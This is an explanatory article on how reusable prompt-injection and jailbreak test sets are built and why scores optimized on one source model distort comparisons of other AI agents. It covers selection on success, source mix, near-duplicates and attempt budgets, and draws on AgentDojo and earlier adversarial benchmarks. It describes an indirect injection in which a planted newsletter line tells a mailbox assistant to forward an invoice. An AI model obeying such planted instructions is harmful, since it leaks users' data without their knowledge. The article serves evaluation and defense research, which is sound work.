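# Whether attacks optimized against one AI agent remain valid tests of others

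## From a successful attack to a reusable test

An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. It can take actions such as sending an email, booking a hotel or running code. The usual way to find out how easily an outsider could make an agent misbehave is to attack it. Testers search for inputs that make one agent misbehave, save them, and later run them against other agents. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on both the agent and where the attacks came from, and the second is easy to forget once anybody can download the attacks.

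### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker. A prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when the attacker hides it in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize the morning's messages. One message looks like a newsletter but contains, near the bottom, an instruction for the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant should treat that instruction as part of the newsletter's text. If it is hijacked, it forwards the invoice, and the user, who sees only the summary, may never find out. The attacker only has to send an email and needs no access to the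 assistant.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so whoever controls some of the data can try to issue instructions. SQL injection exploits much the same flaw by getting a database to run a command entered as ordinary input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls indirect injection against agents "agent hijacking".

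### Building the test set

A reusable test comes out of roughly six steps.

1. Testers choose scenarios. Each scenario pairs a job for the agent with a goal for the attacker: summarize the mail, forward the invoice.
2. They search for attacks on one or more source models, the models against which the attacks take shape. The searcher may be a person at a keyboard, a second language model that rewrites failed attempts, or an optimization program.
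3. They judge which attempts succeeded. A program can check whether the invoice left the mailbox. For vaguer goals, a person or another language model reads the transcript.
4. They keep the successes and throw the rest away. This is selection on success: an attack enters the set because it worked at least once on some model, and that alone can distort later scores.
5. They freeze the set.
6. They run it unchanged on target models and compute a success rate for each.

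*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) introduced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which was built from attacks submitted to a public competition. The organizers ran the submissions through a stricter automatic judge, then drew up to five attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behavior. This produced a set of 4,700 attacks across 44 behaviors, which they tested on 19 models. Most of these models had been in the competition, so the set included attacks that people had found on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not been in the competition, so every attack they faced had been found on other models.

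*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses L for the system under test and L₀ for the system on which the attack was constructed. It calls an attack direct when the two systems are the same and a transfer attack when they differ. The harmful requests and the judge may also differ between the search phase and the final test. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. The paper warns that the name suggests a share of attacks, but many studies compute the share of goals for which at least one of many attacks worked.

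The six steps produce a static test set, a fixed collection of attacks that every target faces unchanged. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes such a benchmark as one that "fixes the attack strings before the defense is deployed." In the mailbox assistant example, a static test delivers the same newsletter to every product. An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a program, changes its attacks in response to the target and its defenses. If one product ignores the newsletter, the attacker rewrites the attack sentence as a calendar notice and keeps revising until something works or the attempt budget (k, the number of tries allowed per scenario) runs out.

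### AgentDojo

The standard example in this field is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at ETH Zurich. It consists of four simulated workplaces with working tools, 97 tasks that a user might set, and 27 goals that an attacker might have. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
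|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A program scores each case by checking the state of the simulated world afterwards, such as whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

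*AgentDojo* describes itself as "not a static test suite", and researchers can plug in any attack, including adaptive ones. But it also ships with a few generic attacks, and the default is one that had worked in preliminary experiments, which is already a mild case of selection on success. Most later users ran the attacks it came with. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have evaluated most defenses against injection on the fixed, hand-written strings supplied with benchmarks of this kind.

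*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes AgentDojo as still the de facto standard in the research literature in late 2026. The version used there has 949 cases, up from 629 in the original experiments. All of the growth is in the workspace suite, which went from 240 cases to 560, so overall AgentDojo scores from 2024 and 2026 average over different mixtures of cases. The attack shipped with AgentDojo has also become much less effective. It succeeded in 47.7% of the original cases on GPT-4o, but Damianakis and Psounis measured success in 10.4% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% (4 of 97) on Claude Haiku 5.5.

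### Three claims

What does a figure like 4.1% entitle anyone to say? People use such scores for three different claims:

1. This target has a weakness.
2. This target is more robust than that one.
3. This target is safe against real attackers.

The claim that a model has a weakness is by far the easiest to support. One successful attack is enough, provided that someone has checked it and recorded the model, its settings and its defenses. It does not matter which model the attack was developed on, how many failures came before it, or why the testers kept it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming (testing by attack) as a kind of "existence proof" and leave it out of their criticism. The main risk is misjudging whether an attack succeeded. The researchers point to a case in which automatic judges frequently scored a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was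 rare with other models. If every attack in the set fails, the tester has learned only that those attacks fail, not that the model has no weakness.

A comparison between targets asks for much more. For Chouldechova and colleagues the two rates have to estimate the same quantity, and they have to estimate it accurately. The number of tries is an obvious place to slip. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98%, so a single-try rate for one system and a best-of-many rate for another are not comparable at all. The judge matters too, in a less obvious way. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester should expect to see is then

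TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of α = 0.5. On the first, the judge catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

Even with equal budgets and a fair judge, an attack can score low because the model is too weak to carry it out. In the original AgentDojo runs, the default attack succeeded in under 1% of cases on Cohere's Command R+, far less often than on GPT-4o. But Command R+ completed only about 25% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even after an injection has redirected them.

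Another difficulty, peculiar to reusable tests, is that an attack tuned on one model does not test all models equally hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, an automated attacker made by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, but cautions against using them to compare models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. Published rankings often reach readers without such a warning. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) repeated figures from an indirect-injection benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol is probably too large to be entirely an artifact of where the attacks came from, but how much of it reflects robustness depends on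 which models the attacks were tuned on, which the percentages alone don't show.

A claim that an agent is safe has to hold against people who choose their attacks after seeing the target, so it needs evidence from adaptive attackers, with their budget, access and effort recorded. A high success rate on a fixed set of old attacks can refute the claim, but a low one does little to support it. When CAISI had red-teamers write new attacks for one Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% with the best ready-made attack to 81%.

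Breadth matters as well, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis put this as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target survives a best-effort attacker who may use only techniques of class c. A test that covers a subset S of all classes C measures the minimum of R_c over S, and

min over S ≥ min over C.

Leaving techniques out can make the target look stronger than it is and can never make it look weaker.

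A failed adaptive search does not prove that an agent is safe. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, tests its defense against a published attack program that learns from its own successful attacks. For most configurations the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence for its defense and limits its claims to attacks that do not adapt. That restraint seems right, and it is too rare. NIST notes more generally that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. Probably no test, then, can prove that an agent is safe against every attacker. A good adaptive evaluation can support the narrower claim that the agent withstood a particular kind of attacker for a particular number of tries.

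### Why testers freeze attacks anyway

Fixed sets remain popular despite all this, and one obvious reason is cost. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about US$35. Gray Swan reports that one live competition it hosted took three weeks and involved 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Automated attackers cost less than people but still much more than a fixed run. Damianakis and Psounis's fullest search on AgentDojo ran the target agent 305,400 times, compared with 949 times for one pass of the attack shipped with the benchmark. They left out the strongest frontier models because attacking those at the same intensity would have exceeded their budget.

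Fixed sets are also repeatable. Ma and colleagues complain that the strongest published adaptive attacks often had a human in the loop, so nobody else can rerun them and get the same result. The packaged version of *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, installs with a single command. A developer can rerun it after every update to check whether an old vulnerability has returned, and a successful attack is good evidence that it has.

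A fixed set of attacks is also the same for every agent tested. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports on 13 models from six providers, all run on the same four AgentDojo suites with the same scoring rules. Such uniformity is hard to get with adaptive attackers, because the search for an attack may go better against one target than another by luck.

Reusing an attack keeps its text the same, but the same text can be a harder test for one model than for another. Debenedetti and colleagues tried versions of their default attack on GPT-4o that differed only in how they addressed the model and its user. The neutral version succeeded in 45.8% of cases. When the text called GPT-4o "Claude", the rate fell to 23.7%. A frozen attack that contains the name of its source model would be weaker in the same way against every other target, and the scores would show only that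 the other models had resisted it better.

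## How choosing attacks by their success distorts a score

Choosing attacks by their success lets in attacks that worked by luck, includes more attacks made against some models than others, fills the set with near-copies, and hides how many tries each success took. These effects are much harder to remove than a model's name, which testers can delete from a frozen attack in a few minutes. The examples marked as invented below use round numbers to show the arithmetic.

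### Lucky successes

Language models generate text partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next run. In an invented pool of 1,000 attacks on one model, 50 are strong and work half the time, while the other 950 are weak and work 2% of the time. Testers try each attack once and keep the successes. On average they keep 25 strong attacks (50 × 0.5) and 19 weak ones (950 × 0.02), 44 in all. If they run those 44 again on the same model, about 13 succeed (25 × 0.5 + 19 × 0.02), or 29%.

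The model did not change between the two runs. The kept attacks had a 100% success rate in the first run only because the testers discarded every attack that failed. If p is an attack's chance of success per try and E is the average over the whole pool, the expected success rate on the rerun is E[p²] / E[p]. This equals 100% only when every attack in the pool either always works or never works.

Giving each attack more tries makes this worse. Suppose the testers allow up to ten tries and keep an attack after its first success. They keep nearly all of the 50 strong attacks, but also about 174 weak ones, and the rerun rate falls to 13%.

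Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with an extremely high midterm score, who will on average do less well on the final even though they have become no less able. Their scores fall because part of the midterm score was luck, which doesn't carry over to the final.

The winner's curse is the same effect in a contest. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes it as the tendency of the winner's estimate to be too high, especially when there are many close competitors. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The curse also affects genetic studies that scan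 for markers of disease. *The projack* looks at ten psoriasis markers that were among the most significant of 480,000 in an initial study. All ten had weaker effects in a larger replication sample.

In *The Great Pretender* (2026), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm ran four automatic jailbreak methods on five open models to look for attacks that succeeded by luck. Under the usual rule, one harmful verdict from the judge counts as a success. When a prompt had to earn that verdict ten times out of ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Most of this luck seems to have come from the judge, itself a language model, because the drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was set to zero. The 12 to 24 points don't estimate how many jailbreaks would fail a second try, because the ten-out-of-ten rule is much stricter than a single rerun. An attack that works 90% of the time passes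 it only 35% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose admitting a prompt to the set only after repeated successes. In the invented pool, requiring two successes in a row leaves about 13 attacks, nearly all of them strong, with a 49% success rate when rerun. But it also removes three-quarters of the strong attacks.

Luck also makes attacks look less transferable than they are. Suppose the testers run their 44 attacks on an exact copy of the first model, and again 29% succeed. Someone who reads this as a transfer rate will conclude that most of the attacks work only on the first model, even though each one works equally well on both. A transfer rate should be compared with the rerun rate on the source model, not with 100%.

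### Which models the attacks came from

Let w_s be the share of the set's attacks that testers found on source model s, and T(s→t) the transfer rate from s to a target t. The target's expected score is

score(t) = Σ w_s × T(s→t),

with the sum running over all source models. If the target is itself a source, one of the terms is T(t→t), its rerun rate on its own attacks.

In an invented case, testers found 300 attacks on model A and 100 on model B, and did not look for any on model D. Every attack works reliably on the model it came from and has a 30% chance of working on any other, so the three models are equally vulnerable. On the combined set of 400 attacks, A's score is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 30% = 82.5%.

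| Model | Attacks found on it | Score on all 400 attacks | Source-excluded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 82.5% | 30% |
| B | 100 | 47.5% | 30% |
| D | 0 | 30% | 30% |

A looks almost three times as vulnerable as D because the testers spent more time on it. In this example, the source-excluded score in the last column removes the whole distortion. It is the rate at which attacks succeed against a target, leaving out the attacks that testers found on that same target.

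The closest measurements come from ordinary benchmarks whose builders keep only the questions that few models in a panel can solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows by algebra that a model's vote on which questions to keep can never raise its own score, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when the rest of the panel is at the threshold, and then a question is kept if the model failed it and dropped if the model solved it. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.1 points on a panel of eight and 0.4 points on a panel of 96, so the loss was very roughly 35 points divided by the size of the panel. Li did not try panels smaller than four. A set of attacks found mostly on one model resembles a panel of one, so the penalty there is probably much larger.

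Li's results also give a reason not to rely entirely on source exclusion. About a third of the penalty carried over to a member's answers in a second prompt format that was not used to choose the questions. When four of the eight panel members came from one model line, non-voting models from that line were about 0.7 points worse off, relative to comparable outsiders, than under a mixed panel. This effect is small, but it could be larger for attacks, because a new version of a model may well share the weakness that an attack exploited in the old one. Excluding the attacks found on version 2 would still leave those found on version 1 in the test. Li recommends reporting panel members and their relatives separately from other models, which also makes sense for attack sets.

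A more basic problem is that source exclusion gives each target a different test. In a variant of the invented case, the testers searched longer on A and found better attacks there. Attacks found on A work on any other model 50% of the time, and those found on B work only 10% of the time. A is tested only on the attacks found on B and scores 10%, while B is tested only on those found on A and scores 50%. D is tested on both sets and scores 40%. The three models are still equally vulnerable, but the source-excluded scores make A look by far the safest. To compare A with B, testers need attacks found on neither, which requires at least one more source model.

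### Near-duplicates

People who find an attack that works tend to try it again with small changes. Most of the variants work too, so they enter the set. A tester learns little more from ten rewordings of one trick than from the trick itself, but they count as ten attacks in the success rate.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they sample patients from a few medical practices. If all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, no advantage in measuring more than one of them. The standard correction turns the number of observations into an effective sample size:

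n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For an attack set, n is the number of attacks and m is the average number in a family, a group of variants on one idea. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how similar the results are within a family. It is 0 if knowing that one variant worked does not help predict whether the others will, and 1 if all the variants in a family always succeed or fail together. The denominator is called the design effect.

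In a hypothetical set of 4,000 attacks, made up of 40 families of 100 with ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, so the set carries about as much information as 44 independent attacks. If the measured success rate is 20%, a tester who treats all 4,000 as independent will report a margin of error of about 1.2 points, when the correct margin is about 12. Adding variants to these families doesn't help, because the effective sample size (n_eff) can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is also about 44.

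A correlation far below 0.9 can still matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to red-team prompts and finds that with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size (n_eff) is 29% of the nominal one. Kaur cautions that n_eff is an approximation that testers should not simply put into the usual confidence interval formulas. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence directly from the scores within each group of questions.

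Real families are rarely all the same size. The protocol for a stroke study, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, uses a version of the design effect that allows for this:

1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1),

where cv is the standard deviation of the family sizes divided by their mean. If the 40 invented families still average 100 attacks but vary enough that cv = 1, the effective sample size drops from 44 to 22.

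Duplicates can also change the score. Suppose another invented set has one family of 910 attacks and nine families of 10. Every attack in the big family succeeds against the first target, and all the others fail. The second target has the opposite results. Counted by attack, the success rates are 91% and 9%. Counted by family, they are 10% and 90%. Which count is more useful depends on the attacker. One who copies whatever is popular will mostly use the big family, while one who tries a single attack from each family will succeed nine times against the second target and once against the first. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone which way the testers counted.

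### How many tries an attack gets

If an attack has probability p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula is right for a single scenario, but testers go wrong when they replace p with a success rate averaged across scenarios. In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance per try against target X in every scenario. Against target Y, it has a 50% chance per try in one scenario out of five and no chance in the rest. With one try per scenario, the attack succeeds in 5% of scenarios against X and 10% against Y. With 20 tries, it succeeds in 64% against X and 20% against Y. The formula would not predict this reversal, because it gives 88% for Y when p is set to Y's average of 10%.

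The formula overshoots whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, because extra tries add nothing in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will. In its AgentDojo experiments, CAISI took five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas putting 57% into the formula gives practically 100%.

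Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreak data covering 159 harmful prompts. Results for each individual prompt followed the formula, but the average success rate across prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts with a tiny chance of success kept failing for thousands of attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts.

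It is possible to predict the average properly, but this takes a model of how p varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large k the success rate is then approximately

1 − c × k^(−α),

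where c is a constant and α is small when many prompts have a success probability near zero. With α = 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries halve the share of prompts that have not yet given way. From 100 tries per prompt, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found a reversal like the invented one, this time between attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, making random changes to the text of a prompt worked less often on the first try than a method called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

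All of this assumes that the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run in which one group of attacks used the same text on all hundred tries, against a model whose randomness was switched off, so the tries were close to one try repeated a hundred times. As a check, the paper suggests counting the distinct responses for each harmful request, dividing by the number of tries, and reporting the median. In its main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.

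The attempt budget matters both when testers build a set and when they run it. A frozen attack does not show whether it worked on the first try or the four-hundredth, so a set can mix strong attacks with ones that succeeded by luck during a very long search. Searching longer on one model also raises that model's share of the set, w_s, and therefore its own score.

### Two kinds of overfitting

Overfitting means matching the cases used for training or tuning so closely that the result does not carry over to new ones. In attack testing, either the attack or the defense can overfit.

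An attack overfits its source model when the search exploits a quirk that other models lack. Its success rate stays high on the source and falls on other models, which makes the source look worse than its competitors and the competitors look safer than they would against an attacker working on them directly. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes transfer across prompts within one model from transfer across models with the same prompt. An attack might carry over from one email task to another and still fail on every other model, or the reverse, so testing it on new tasks doesn't show whether it works on new models.

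A defense overfits the test set when its developers train or tune it on the attacks in that set, or on similar ones. The target's score then falls more than its real risk. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to reject injected instructions and found that they had learned to reject text because it came late in the prompt or contained words common in attacks, even when the text was harmless. The models still rejected most attacks on standard benchmarks, which readers often take as a sign of robustness.

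Public attack sets make this kind of overfitting easy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful requests, on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Every guardrail did worse on the new prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 65% accuracy to 24%, and Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell 57 points. The paper suggests overfitting or leaked test data as possible causes. But it describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as embedded in context, so part of the gap may come from the new prompts being harder.

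For any target other than the source, both kinds of overfitting lower the score, so a low score alone doesn't show which is responsible. Comparing the dates of the models and attacks can help. If a model was finished before the attacks existed and still resists them, it wasn't trained on them, so a poor fit between attack and target, or real robustness, is a likelier explanation. If only models released after the attacks were published do well, their defenses may be overfitted to those attacks. Rewording the attacks is another check, because a defense that has memorized particular phrases should do noticeably worse against the same trick in new words.

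### What the corrections repair

To correct for luck, testers can run every kept attack again, on its source model as well as on the targets, and compute the score from the new results alone. They must not then discard the failures and report the rest, since that would again select attacks by their success. The general error is using the same data to select cases and then to measure them, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping." Dividing the data in advance also prevents it. When CAISI developed its new attacks on Claude, it used one random part of the email and calendar tasks for the search and measured the 81% success rate on the others.

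Image recognition gives the clearest example of how much difference remeasuring can make. Researchers built a second version of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, and tried to match the original's difficulty by matching the share of annotators who agreed with each picture's label. Models still did 11 to 14% worse on the new set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to chance in the annotators' votes. The new pictures came from a pool of generally lower quality, so their high agreement scores were more likely to be due to luck.

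Engstrom and colleagues compare this bias to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged ones that always land heads. After ten flips of every coin, a few fair coins will have shown ten heads. Those flips can't distinguish them from the rigged coins, but ten more would. When the researchers collected new votes and corrected for the bias, the unexplained drop shrank from 11.7% to 3.6%.

Rerunning the selected attacks does not recover the ones the testers discarded, such as the 25 strong attacks in the first invented pool that failed their only try. It also does not change the mix of source models, remove duplicates, or correct the judge's consistent mistakes, which the judge will probably repeat. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each target.

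Equal search effort means giving the same attacker the same number of tries against every target. This stops a model from looking bad merely because testers spent longer on it, but it doesn't balance the resulting set of attacks. Suppose 1,000 tries on each of two models produce 200 working attacks on the weaker model and 20 on the stronger. If every attack works again on the model it was found on, and 30% transfer to the other model, the pooled set gives attack success rates of 94% for the weaker model and 36% for the stronger. A tester who has run an equal search on every target would do better to report the search success rates, 20% and 2%, because pooling reduces a tenfold difference to less than a threefold one.

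An attacker can spend equal effort on two targets but be more skilled against one of them, as with an automated attacker trained on one company's models. Chance also affects a search more than the number of tries suggests, because the tries aren't independent. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run only one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent repetition means starting the whole search again with a different operator or random seed. Running one campaign against each target therefore gives a sample of one per target, however many tries each campaign contained.

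## Earlier test sets built from one model's mistakes

Researchers in image recognition and language understanding faced this problem several years before anyone collected attacks on AI agents. Their models were scoring so high on the standard tests that the tests could barely separate them, so the researchers built harder tests from examples that a particular model had got wrong. They then had to work out what a score on such a test meant for every other model.

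### Images that fool more than one classifier

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, gets it wrong while a person still sees the original object. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether an image made for one classifier would fool others. They took 100 photographs that five classifiers all labeled correctly and altered them against one classifier at a time. The images made for ResNet-152 fooled the other four classifiers between 81% and 89% of the time. Those made for GoogLeNet, which has a different design, fooled them between 61% and 81% of the time.

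Any wrong answer counted as a success in these trials. In others, Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label for each photograph in advance, such as "sea lion" for a pug, and altered the image to make the source classifier give that label. The source always did, but no other classifier gave the chosen label more than 4% of the time. When the researchers used somewhat heavier alterations and worked against four classifiers at once, the fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which one they had left out. Seven years later, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still described transfer as far from perfect, particularly between networks of different designs.

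### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for unaltered photographs that would fool classifiers as reliably as altered ones. They downloaded pictures for 200 of ImageNet's categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and tested two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and selected clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers kept 80. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures, of which people classify about 90% correctly.

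The two filtering networks score zero by construction. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, repeating nearly all of their mistakes, so the strict filter seems to have let in very few mistakes that were due to chance. Other classifiers also did badly. AlexNet, a much weaker network, scored 1.77%, and DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%. The deeper ResNet-152 reached 6.05%, and the best model tested, DeiT-base, which works on different principles, reached 28.2%. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 categories.

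This is largely good evidence of shared weaknesses, but the choice of filter also affected the scores. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted scores on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary pictures for a large collection of classifiers. The curve has a "knee" at ResNet-50's level of accuracy. Less accurate classifiers all score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise steeply with accuracy among the more accurate ones. The set can therefore hardly rank models weaker than ResNet-50, the model used to filter it, and it magnifies differences between models slightly stronger than ResNet-50. Filtering with a stronger model would probably have moved the knee.

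Recent models do much better on the set. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores from 69.3% to 87.3% for five recent image models. Three of the five scored higher on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary ImageNet test, although ImageNet-A covers fewer and more distinct categories, which makes high scores easier to get. Researchers still use the set. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (November 2026) lists what appears to be the same set, as "ImageNet-Adv.", among 26 standard benchmarks.

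### Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Guessing gets a third of the answers right. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write sentences that would fool a model. Each worker received a passage and the answer that the sentence should have. Workers saw the model's response to every attempt and stopped when they fooled it or ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten later). Two other people then checked whether the intended answer was right, and a third broke ties. Only sentences that had fooled the model and passed this check could enter the test set.

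After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process. The writers worked against BERT, a 2018 language model, in round 1 and its successor RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn so that writers would not exploit one copy's quirks. The first three rows below show the accuracy of models all trained on the same data, which included examples from every round.

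| Model | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The version the writers faced | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |

The scores in the last row are worse than guessing. They reflect how the test was built and are almost no evidence of how well those versions understood English. RoBERTa beat BERT by 16.4 points on the sentences written against BERT, but by less than a point on those written against RoBERTa. XLNet, a model from a different family, trailed RoBERTa by 6.2 points in round 1 and led it by 1.8 and 3.9 points in rounds 2 and 3. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa may have narrowed partly because the later rounds were harder for every model. That can't explain why XLNet overtook RoBERTa, but a penalty on the source model, as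 in the source-mix formula, can.

Adversarial NLI gained a fourth round in 2021, in which writers tried to fool models with two different architectures. At that point the best models got only about half of rounds 2 and 3 right, and GPT-3 was barely above chance. Those results are now far too old to be much evidence about current models, but researchers have made the mistake of using old results from this kind of test that way before. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes a 2017 reading test in which a program added misleading sentences to the passages. The best system of 2017 scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test, and a 2019 system scored 69. Papers published after that still cited the 2017 failures as evidence about "current" systems.

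### Eighteen models as filters

Nie and colleagues used only two source models, BERT and RoBERTa, which is too few to show a general pattern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn to remove the easy questions from four existing tests, two of natural language inference and two of common-sense reasoning.

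Their method, AFLite, starts from a partly trained copy of the model and records its internal representation of each question. The researchers train many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a different random part of the training data. They remove a test question as too easy if enough of the classifiers answer it correctly, and repeat the process until few questions are left to remove. Separately trained versions of all 18 models then answer the remaining questions.

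Stronger filters made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Filtering also lowered the ranking of models that shared the filter's pretrained base. These models nearly always dropped several places, except for the weakest, which had no room to drop, and none rose. Because they had gone through their own separate training, the drop in ranking must come from something that models with a common base share.

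The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. Phang and colleagues think some of this variation may be noise. On the two inference tests, the strongest filters pushed all the scores into a band between about 35% and 45%, where a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking. Scores on the common-sense tests stayed further from chance, and the stronger models still tended to score higher, though not in a fixed order. A set of attacks on which nearly every target scores close to zero should rank those targets about as unreliably as the inference tests did.

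Stronger filters also kept more of the questions that human annotators had disagreed on, so comparisons between models came to depend on the questions with the least certain answers. Attack sets that rely on a judge's opinion may collect borderline cases in the same way. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and never measuring a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

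### The dispute over validity

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They object partly to the incentives this creates. The test contains only the source model's mistakes, so a new model can top the ranking by making fewer mistakes or merely different ones. Developers could even avoid the source's training data on purpose so that their model would fail on other examples. They also object that filtering removes whatever the source model already does well, so a new model's score doesn't fall if it has lost one of those skills.

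Bowman goes further and calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up of those mistakes. A careful person would also score zero on a test made up of questions where their reasonable reading differed from the majority's. Yet Bowman found papers that cited Adversarial NLI as proof of what language models in general cannot do, without mentioning that its builders had kept only examples a model got wrong.

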